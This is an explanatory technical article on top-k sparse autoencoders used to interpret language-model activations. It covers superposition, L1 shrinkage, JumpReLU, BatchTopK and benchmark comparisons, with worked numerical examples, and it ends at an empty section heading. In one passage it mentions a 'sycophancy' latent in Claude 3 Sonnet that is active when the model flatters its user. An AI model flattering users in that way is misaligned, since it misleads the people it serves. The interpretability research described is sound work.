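# Top-k sparse autoencoders for reading the internal concepts of neural networks

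## Activation vectors, mixed neurons and learned dictionaries

A top-k sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It rewrites the list of numbers produced by one layer of the larger network as a sum of a few directions, picked from a long learned list called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries on OpenAI's GPT-4. By October 2026, the wider family of sparse autoencoders had a large literature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah,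 Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies from language processing alone.

### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design that most language models use, researchers usually study the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running total. The total starts as the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token, and each layer reads the total and adds its own output. At each token, the stream is a vector that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

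There is little reason to expect that we can understand a residual stream vector by reading it one entry at a time. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the maps to match. Every entry would then mean something different, but the model's behaviour would be unchanged. Reading single entries is more likely to work inside a layer's MLP block, which processes each token separately. The block applies a non-linear function to each entry, which gives these entries, called neurons, a special status.

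Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader can learn little about what the network is doing from a list of what such a neuron responds to, though later comparisons suggest that neurons may be more readable on their own than these cases imply.

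### Superposition and the linear hypothesis

The best-known explanation for mixed neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. This is an assumption about trained networks, and mixed neurons do not prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two neurons can represent only two features, along perpendicular directions, and each neuron will still respond to both if those directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

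Bricken and colleagues describe another way mixed neurons can arise. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two of them, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

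A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features rarely occur together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a layer that consists of one number, $h$, and has to represent two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Let $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means the first feature is present, −1 the second, and 0 neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is again 0. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 10,000. Recovering the features accurately requires a non-linear function. Clipping negative values to zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear formula recovers half, however rare the features become.

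So the trick depends on features being rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained toy networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (present on nearly every input), the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in opposite pairs, like $f_1$ and $f_2$ above. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

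Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so when one is active, a readout for another picks up a little of it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be to keep this interference tolerable. If at most $K$ out of $M$ possible features are active on any input, on the order of $K^2 \log M$ dimensions are enough for a linear readout of every feature, and not many fewer will suffice. The required width grows only with the logarithm of $M$ but roughly quadruples when $K$ doubles, so a layer can store a very large number of features if each input activates very few of them. The theorem doesn't establish whether trained language models use this capacity.

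All of this presupposes that features correspond to directions in the first place. That second assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state as a postulate:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i a_i, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the } z_i \text{ non-zero.}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $d$ entries, $a_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $z_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that feature is present. In their example, the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the non-zero terms might include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. The terms for cats and algebraic geometry would be zero.

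Few people expect the equation to hold exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues review some work that models parts of the activation space as subspaces or curved surfaces, which no single direction can capture. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, one can try to recover the directions and strengths from a large sample of activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two steps. An encoder turns $x$ into $n$ activations, one for each latent (each entry of the dictionary), and a decoder turns those activations back into an approximation of $x$. The older ReLU version, which Bricken and colleagues used and Gao and colleagues took as their baseline, is

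$$\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The hats mark the autoencoder's estimates, which may not match the $z_i$ of the hypothesis. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $d \times n$, and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ have $n$ and $d$ entries respectively. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of one latent. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the centred input and adds an offset. The ReLU function then replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves the latent inactive. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, by its activation and adds up the results. The dictionary size $n$ is normally several times $d$. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues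 examined most closely, $d$ was 512 and $n$ was 4,096, so each matrix held about 2.1 million numbers.

The two directions of a latent can differ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced them to be the same because they thought whatever detects a feature should also define it. Garg and colleagues give a reason to let them differ. To read one feature cleanly, a readout should be nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, and a feature's own direction is not always perpendicular enough.

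Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat z \rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$. What one would really like to penalise is the number of active latents. That number changes in jumps, however, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, explain. The L1 sum is a workable stand-in with some awkward habits. An autoencoder could cut its penalty for nothing by making activations smaller and decoder columns longer, so researchers hold the columns at length one. The penalty also pulls activations below their proper values, a bias that goes by the name of shrinkage.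 A top-k autoencoder has no L1 penalty and simply keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each input.

### Early history

The idea comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to describe natural images with a sparse code, and found that this could account for how simple cells in the visual cortex respond. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, turned to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Classical sparse coding searches for the best activations for each input. An autoencoder replaces this search with one pass through an encoder, which sometimes produces a worse code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this the amortization gap. Makhzani and Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Yun and colleagues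 applied dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream in 2021. The early sparse-autoencoder dictionaries for language models came from Cunningham and colleagues in September 2023 and Bricken and colleagues that October.

### Measuring a dictionary

Five quantities recur in almost every paper on the subject.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of latents active on an input, averaged over inputs | Activations of 0, 3, 0 and 0.5 give an L0 of 2 |
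| L1 | Sum of the absolute activations | The same activations give an L1 of 3.5 |
| Reconstruction error | Squared distance between $x$ and $\hat x$, usually divided by the error of always predicting the mean vector | An average distance of 2, where predicting the mean gives 10, is an error of 0.2 |
| Explained variance | Share of the variation in $x$ that the reconstruction preserves; 1 minus the normalised error | An error of 0.2 means an explained variance of 0.8 |
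| Downstream loss | The network's own prediction error when $\hat x$ replaces $x$ | A model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 after the swap |

Reconstruction error means little without L0. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes as a baseline principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that re-expresses data along its main axes of variation. PCA reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the width of the model, so its description is no simpler than the original vector. A dictionary can also score well on both measures and still reveal no structure. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible vector, which could reconstruct everything with a single active latent per input.

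Downstream loss shows whether the information discarded by the autoencoder affects the network's predictions. Papers often convert it to "loss recovered", a scale on which a vector of zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Even poor reconstructions tend to score well on this scale, because replacing the residual stream with zeros does so much damage. The 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

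### Features, latents and concepts

These numbers measure how well a dictionary rebuilds vectors, but people build dictionaries to find out what a network represents, which requires distinguishing features, latents and concepts. A *feature* is a property that the network represents, whether or not any dictionary captures it. A *latent* is an entry in a trained dictionary, which the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". A *concept* is a property that a person can name and recognise in examples. Many papers, including the one by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, write "feature" where this report writes "latent", so readers can easily assume a match between latents and the network's features that nobody has shown.

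A network can have features that match no human concept. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might rely on some chemical structure that no person yet understands. An autoencoder can also have latents that match no feature, because it is trained only on activation vectors and may pick up regularities of the training text that the network never uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests dictionaries on artificial data whose true features are known. Of the designs it compares, the one with the highest explained variance recovered those features poorly, and the one that recovered them best had poor explained variance.

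A sensible name for a latent may still misdescribe what the network represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "sycophancy" latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. The latent could track that behaviour without the model representing the concept of sycophancy.

Feature, latent and concept nearly coincide in the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the network uses the latent's direction. However, the latent was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic-script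 latent was active instead.

The central question about these dictionaries is when a latent, a feature and a concept match. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that different parts of this question need different evidence. A latent can be linked to a concept by a description that predicts when it fires on text not used to write the description. Showing that the latent matches something the network computes with requires interventions on the network and controls for the damage caused by reconstruction. There may also be no single right set of features to find. Peng and colleagues prove that if their postulate holds exactly and features occur in rich enough combinations, only one dictionary of the given size and sparsity fits the activation vectors. Without those conditions, two quite different dictionaries might describe the same network equally well.

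## How the top-k rule selects latents

A top-k autoencoder scores each latent by the dot product of its encoder direction with the centred input, then keeps the $k$ highest scores as activations and sets all the others to zero. Gao and colleagues define it as follows, with hats again marking the autoencoder's estimates:

$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 .$$

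The decoder is the same as in the ReLU version, but the encoder has no offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ and the loss has no L1 penalty. The penalty is unnecessary because the encoder cannot activate more than $k$ latents. Training minimises only reconstruction error, apart from an auxiliary term that Gao and colleagues add to revive dead latents. Researchers can therefore choose L0 directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of $\lambda$ and see what L0 each one gives.

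### A worked example

Suppose a dictionary has six latents, an input gives them scores of 3.1, 2.4, 2.3, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, and $k = 2$. The encoder keeps the two highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the activations are (3.1, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0). The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat x = 3.1\,d_1 + 2.4\,d_2 + b_{\text{pre}}$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. A plain ReLU would have kept all five positive scores. Real dictionaries are much larger, and the encoder keeps a much smaller fraction of their latents. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, keep 20 latents out of 65,536 when they analyse DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a language model trained to reason before answering.

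Latent 3 contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below that of latent 2. In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues noted that the highest rejected score is almost always well above zero. Their code also applies a ReLU after the selection, in case fewer than $k$ scores are positive, but that case is so rare that the training curves look the same without the ReLU.

If the six decoder directions are perpendicular and each score is exactly the amount of its direction in the input, the squared length of the centred input is the sum of the squared scores, 21.31. With $k = 2$, the reconstruction keeps only the two largest terms in that sum, which leaves a squared error of 5.94, or 28% of the total. Keeping latent 3 as well, with $k = 3$, would reduce the error to 0.65, or 3%.

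Training then adjusts the latents to shrink $r = x - \hat x$, the part of the vector that the reconstruction misses. A gradient step moves the decoder direction $d_i$ of each active latent towards $r$, in proportion to the latent's activation. It also changes the latent's encoder direction, to raise the score if $d_i$ points along $r$ and to lower it if $d_i$ points the other way. For a rejected latent, both gradients are zero. In the example, latents 1 and 2 change and latents 3 to 6 stay as they are. Adding latent 3 would remove most of the remaining error, but raising its score from 2.3 to 2.35 would leave the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero. A latent that the top-k rule does not select for any input stops changing altogether, which is one way that latents die.

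### Origins in image recognition

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed the rule as a way to learn useful representations of images. They trained autoencoders on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and photographs of toys (NORB), then gave the activations to a simple classifier. On MNIST, a classifier given raw pixels mislabeled 7.20% of the test images. With 1,000 latents and $k = 25$, the error rate was 1.35%, compared with 1.60% for the best rival method in their table. On NORB, the error rate fell from 23% for raw pixels to 8.6%. They also used trained encoders as starting points for classifiers, which they then trained with labels. This cut the MNIST error rate from 1.60% to 1.08%, though another kind of autoencoder did better.

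The method was appealing partly because it was fast, since encoding an image takes only one matrix multiplication and a sort. Makhzani and Frey made each latent's encoder and decoder directions the same and kept an encoder offset, but otherwise their training procedure was close to the one Gao and colleagues used on language models a decade later. They found that individual latents had learned pen strokes in the digits, but they judged the method mainly by classification error and did not aim to describe the internal concepts of another network.

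When $k$ is small from the start, the top-k rule keeps selecting the same few latents from early in training, and the rest never get a gradient. To avoid this, Makhzani and Frey began with $k = 100$ and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. Cheng and colleagues later used a similar schedule, lowering $k$ from 200 to 20 early in training.

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks activations

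Gao and colleagues' first argument for top-k was that it removes the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. One latent is enough to show the problem. Let the centred input be $a\,d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, of length one, and $a > 0$ is the amount present. If the latent's activation is $\hat z$, the reconstruction is $\hat z\,d$ and the loss is

$$(a - \hat z)^2 + \lambda\,\lvert \hat z \rvert .$$

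For positive $\hat z$ the derivative is $-2(a - \hat z) + \lambda$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\hat z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

and if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$ the best activation is zero. The correct answer was $a$, so the penalty takes the same amount, $\lambda/2$, off every activation that survives.

For the same six scores, with perpendicular directions and $\lambda = 1.2$, the penalty subtracts 0.6 from each of the first three activations, leaving 2.5, 1.8 and 1.7, and sets the others to zero. The squared error is 1.73, compared with 0.65 if the same three activations were not reduced. Leaving only two latents active requires raising $\lambda$ to 4.6, which reduces the third activation from 2.3 to zero and the first two to 0.8 and 0.1. The error is then 16.52, compared with 5.94 for top-k with $k = 2$. Top-k also drops latent 3, but it leaves the other two at 3.1 and 2.4 because its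 loss has no penalty on activation size.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same result and looked for the effect in a small language model, Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original vectors. They then gave each latent an adjustable scale and retrained the decoder without the penalty, keeping the encoder fixed. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and closed 24% of the gap in the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Their derivation implies that the loss of strength does not depend on how often a feature occurs, but in practice it did. This suggests that the one-latent calculation is incomplete, and they suspect interference from other features.

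Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in their paper on Gated autoencoders that the penalty may also have led training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling the activations will not fix.

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by running the encoder, recording which latents were active, and fixing both that set and the decoder. They then searched for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest squared error. If an autoencoder has shrunk its activations, this search should raise them. The activations rose on average for ReLU autoencoders. For top-k autoencoders, they changed less and showed no tendency to rise.

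Searching for the best activations, with the chosen latents and decoder held fixed, improved the reconstructions of both ReLU and top-k autoencoders, so even a top-k encoder does not find the best activations for the latents it chooses. The new values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage, a defect of L1 training, explains only some of the difference. The rest of top-k's advantage must come from a better choice of latents, better decoder directions or both.

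### Where the threshold comes from

Top-k is one of several designs that avoid shrinkage by deciding separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain why a ReLU has trouble doing both at once. A latent's score is usually high when its feature is present and low when it is absent, but interference from other features often keeps the low scores above zero. A ReLU lets these false positives through. A more negative encoder offset would screen them out, but it would also lower every true activation by the same amount. A suitable threshold would instead block low scores and leave high ones unchanged.

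The designs differ mainly in how they set this threshold. The last column of the table shows what each design gives for the six scores, with an offset or threshold picked for illustration.

| Design | When a latent is active | How sparsity is enforced | The six scores become |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Score plus a learned offset is above zero | L1 penalty on the activations | 2.5, 1.8, 1.7, 0, 0, 0 (offset −0.6) |
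| Gated | A separate gate is open | L1 penalty on the gate's scores | 3.1, 2.4, 2.3, 0, 0, 0 (threshold 2) |
| JumpReLU | Score is above the latent's own learned threshold | Penalty on the number of active latents | 3.1, 2.4, 2.3, 0, 0, 0 (threshold 2) |
| Top-k | Score is among the $k$ highest on this input | Fixed limit $k$, no penalty | 3.1, 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 0 ($k = 2$) |

For each latent, a Gated autoencoder computes a gate, which determines whether the latent is active, and a separate value for its strength. The L1 penalty acts only on the gate, so it does not directly shrink the strengths. To save parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the two calculations share encoder directions, up to a scale factor. They show that this sharing makes a Gated autoencoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder, although the training loss is different.

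In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent $i$ has a positive threshold $\theta_i$. A score above $\theta_i$ passes unchanged and a lower one becomes zero. Training penalises L0 itself, which is difficult because L0 changes in jumps. On the example input, moving a threshold from 1.0 to 1.1 has no effect because no score lies between the two. Over a large sample of inputs, some scores do, so the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average loss from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold settles where dropping a latent that only just exceeds it would add $\lambda$ to the reconstruction error. For a single latent with no interference, dropping an activation of $a$ adds $a^2$ to the error and keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, so the threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. A $\lambda$ of 4 gives the threshold of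 2 in the table.

Top-k fits the same template. Let $s_i$ be the score of latent $i$ and let $\tau(x)$ be the $k$-th highest score on input $x$. If there are no ties and the $k$ highest scores are positive,

$$\hat z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The top-k rule is a JumpReLU whose threshold, $\tau(x)$, is recalculated for every input and is the same for all latents. In the example $\tau(x)$ is 2.4, so a score of 2.3 is too low. If the next token produced scores of 2.3, 0.9, 0.4 and lower, $\tau(x)$ would be 0.9 and a score of 2.3 would be the highest. A standard JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which stays the same for every input. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a JumpReLU threshold does not depend on the scores of the other latents.

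Because the encoder has no offset, every latent needs a dot product of at least $\tau(x)$ to be selected. If an offset $b_i$ were added to each score before the selection, latent $i$ would need a dot product of at least $\tau(x) - b_i$, and the threshold would again differ from latent to latent.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much the moving threshold matters after training by replacing it with a single fixed threshold in trained top-k autoencoders. As long as the average number of active latents was no higher than the $k$ used in training, the reconstruction error was about the same as with top-k selection at the same sparsity. With lower thresholds, which let in more latents, it was worse. So the per-input threshold matters mostly during training, and a top-k autoencoder can run without it at some settings. During training, top-k selection forces every token to use the same number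 of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal, and later designs relax the constraint.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive three of the four designs by applying a single step of a standard optimisation method to classical sparse coding. If the sparsity term is an L1 penalty, the step yields a shifted ReLU. A fixed penalty for each active latent yields JumpReLU, and a limit of $k$ active latents yields top-k. The derivation also shows that all these designs assume activations cannot be negative. In the example, every design discards the score of −0.5, although it may mean that the input contains the opposite of whatever latent 6 detects. An autoencoder then needs two latents for a pair of opposites such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values. With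 $k = 5$, their version would keep −0.5 and drop 0.2. They report better reconstruction than top-k and JumpReLU on four language models, and show a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

### How top-k ranks against other designs

In a 2024 study published at ICLR in 2025, Gao and colleagues used GPT-2 small to compare top-k with the designs then available, including ProLU, a close relative of JumpReLU. With 32,768 latents, top-k had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and was about level with Gated. With L0 fixed at 128, the error also fell faster for top-k than for ReLU as the dictionary grew. Only top-k can hit an L0 of exactly 128, so the figures for the other designs at that level are interpolations. Top-k's advantage was larger on downstream loss, which is GPT-2's prediction error when the reconstructions replace its own activations.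 With 131,072 latents, top-k had a lower downstream loss than every alternative at the same L0, and also at the same reconstruction error.

JumpReLU autoencoders caught up with top-k in July 2024, when Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and top-k autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU's downstream loss was at least as good as top-k's and often slightly better, and it was consistently better than Gated's. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, because it treats each latent separately and needs no sorting.

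*SAEBench* gives a broader ranking, based on over 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Its main results are for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. When L0 is below 100, BatchTopK ranks first in reconstruction and top-k second. BatchTopK selects the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) and ReLU follow in that order. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of the differences become very small, though ReLU and p-annealing still lag.

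*SAEBench* includes eight measures, one of which is reconstruction. The Matryoshka design, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, ranks fifth on reconstruction at low L0, but it leads on five of the eight measures, including tests of whether single latents match known concepts and whether different concepts use different latents. This is weak evidence against top-k selection, because the Matryoshka autoencoders in the benchmark choose their latents with BatchTopK and change the loss instead.

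Results from 2026 are consistent with these findings. *SynthSAEBench* found BatchTopK and JumpReLU to be nearly equivalent on artificial data. It also reports that *SAEBench* scores vary considerably between training runs, so small differences in rank mean little. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses *SAEBench*'s core measures to compare top-k with a new design that starts from a trained top-k autoencoder and keeps nearly the same L0. The new design is slightly better in most comparisons. At around 640 active latents, top-k and JumpReLU perform almost equally well. Plain top-k is no longer the best design by any of the main measures, but its reconstruction is close enough to the best that its simplicity remains a good reason to use it.

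### From a hard limit to nameable concepts

None of these results explains why a limit on active latents should produce concepts that people can name. The loss contains nothing about people or names. The argument has to go through the structure of the activation vectors:

1. Each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set.
2. If a dictionary's directions match those features, it can rebuild the vectors accurately with few latents. A dictionary of mixed directions cannot.
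3. So if training produces a dictionary that is accurate with only $k$ latents, its directions match the features, and the $k$ highest scores pick out the features that are present.
4. Most features are properties that a person can name.
5. So most latents stand for something a person can name.

Step 1 is the linear representation hypothesis plus sparsity, and step 4 is a guess about what networks represent. Step 3 needs evidence most, because it relies on inferring from a low error that the autoencoder has found the right directions.

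The limit on active latents favours separate latents for features that rarely occur together, if the dictionary has room for both. Suppose Arabic script and legal vocabulary are two such features, with perpendicular directions $d_A$ and $d_B$, and a mixed latent has direction $(d_A + d_B)/\sqrt{2}$. On an input that contains one unit of $d_A$ alone, the mixed latent's closest reconstruction is half a unit of each direction, which leaves a squared error of ½. A latent for $d_A$ alone would leave no error.

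Now suppose the two features are tennis and Wimbledon, which nearly always occur together in equal strength. The mixed latent rebuilds their sum exactly and takes up one of the $k$ places, while separate latents would take up two, so the same limit now favours the mixture. A person could probably still name that latent, but it would not match either feature. *SAEBench* makes a related criticism, that training for sparsity can reward an autoencoder for combining separate concepts.

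Step 3 also assumes that the highest scores belong to the features that are present. Makhzani and Frey proved that this holds under certain conditions. Suppose an input is an exact sum of $k$ dictionary directions of length one, with positive strengths from $z_1$, the largest, down to $z_k$, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction, the $k$ highest scores identify the right latents whenever

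$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}.$$

With $k = 2$ and strengths of 3.1 and 2.4, this requires every cosine to be below about 0.19. The condition gets much stricter as $k$ grows. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, about 34 features are active on an average input. Even if all of them were equally strong, the theorem would require cosines below 0.015. The typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine of about 0.15, ten times that limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so top-k may still select correctly at realistic values of $k$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

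When directions overlap, top-k can keep a latent whose score comes largely from another latent's feature. Suppose that in the six-latent example each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine of 0.5, and $d_3$ is perpendicular to $d_1$. The 3.1 units of $d_1$ then contribute 1.55 to the score of latent 2. Subtracting latent 1's contribution from the input leaves latent 2 with a score of 0.85, while latent 3 still has 2.3. Top-k scores all the latents at once, so it keeps latents 1 and 2. A method called Matching Pursuit picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, so it would keep latents 1 and 3.

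In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit's more careful selection produced the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly, even though step 1 holds for that data by construction. It lowered the error by using accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka recovered the features best. These results are direct evidence that low error at a fixed L0 does not prove that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the warning to other common measures, including interpretability scores.

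There is some evidence that top-k latents are easier to describe than ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues automatically described latents in GPT-2 small with short patterns of tokens. The patterns for top-k latents caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as those for latents from ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar L0, with only slightly lower precision. This is probably because top-k removes many weak activations that have little to do with what the latent mainly detects.

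Human ratings differ less between designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate whether each of 405 latents from Gemma 2 9B was mostly about one thing, and the ratings for top-k, JumpReLU and Gated latents were similar. In the earlier study of Gated autoencoders, raters had found Gated latents about as interpretable as ReLU ones. The hard limit therefore probably does little to make top-k latents easier to name, since designs that reach sparsity through a penalty do about as well.

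## Letting the number of active latents vary

A top-k autoencoder uses exactly $k$ latents on every token, so a full stop gets as many as a technical term. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues suggested fixing only the average number of active latents.

Suppose $k = 2$ and a dictionary has four latents with perpendicular directions. The table gives each latent's score on two tokens and compares two ways of dividing four activations between the tokens.

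| Token | Scores | Two latents each | Squared error | Four highest overall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.0, 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Technical term | 2.9, 2.5, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.9, 2.5 | 8.08 | 2.9, 2.5, 2.2 | 3.24 |
| Total | | | 8.13 | | 3.45 |

A second latent on the full stop reduces the error by only 0.16, while a third latent on the technical term reduces it by 4.84. If the full stop gets one latent and the technical term gets three, the total error falls by more than half and the average is still two latents per token.

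### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, automated this trade by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs:

1. Encode a batch of $B$ inputs, which gives $nB$ scores for a dictionary of $n$ latents.
2. Rank all the scores together, keep the $kB$ highest and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct each input from whichever of its latents survived, and train on the reconstruction error, with the same auxiliary term for dead latents as in top-k.
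4. After training, replace the ranking with a fixed threshold $\theta$. To find it, take the lowest surviving activation in each of a number of batches and average them.

They used batches of 4,096 tokens. With $k = 32$ and 12,288 latents, step 2 keeps 131,072 scores out of about 50 million.

Inference needs a different rule because the training rule makes a token's latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. In the example, the technical term gets three latents when its neighbour is a full stop, but it would get only one if its neighbour had scores of 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.6, even though the term's activation vector would be the same. That is tolerable in training, where batches are large and mixed, but not when someone wants to know what a particular token activates. With the fixed threshold, the autoencoder becomes a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all latents. This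 is still the standard procedure. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of it throughout.

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders for one layer each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text. At an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than top-k on both models and did less damage to their predictions. The advantage held at other values of $k$ and, on GPT-2 small, at nearly all dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576. BatchTopK also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it always reconstructed better than JumpReLU but did less damage to predictions only at $k = 16$.

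The number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens every text, which is always the same and carries almost no information. Top-k clearly wastes latents on this marker, but it is an unusually easy case.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the same idea across layers, using transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It fixes the total number of active latents per token but lets some layers use more of them than others.

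### Predicting k from the input

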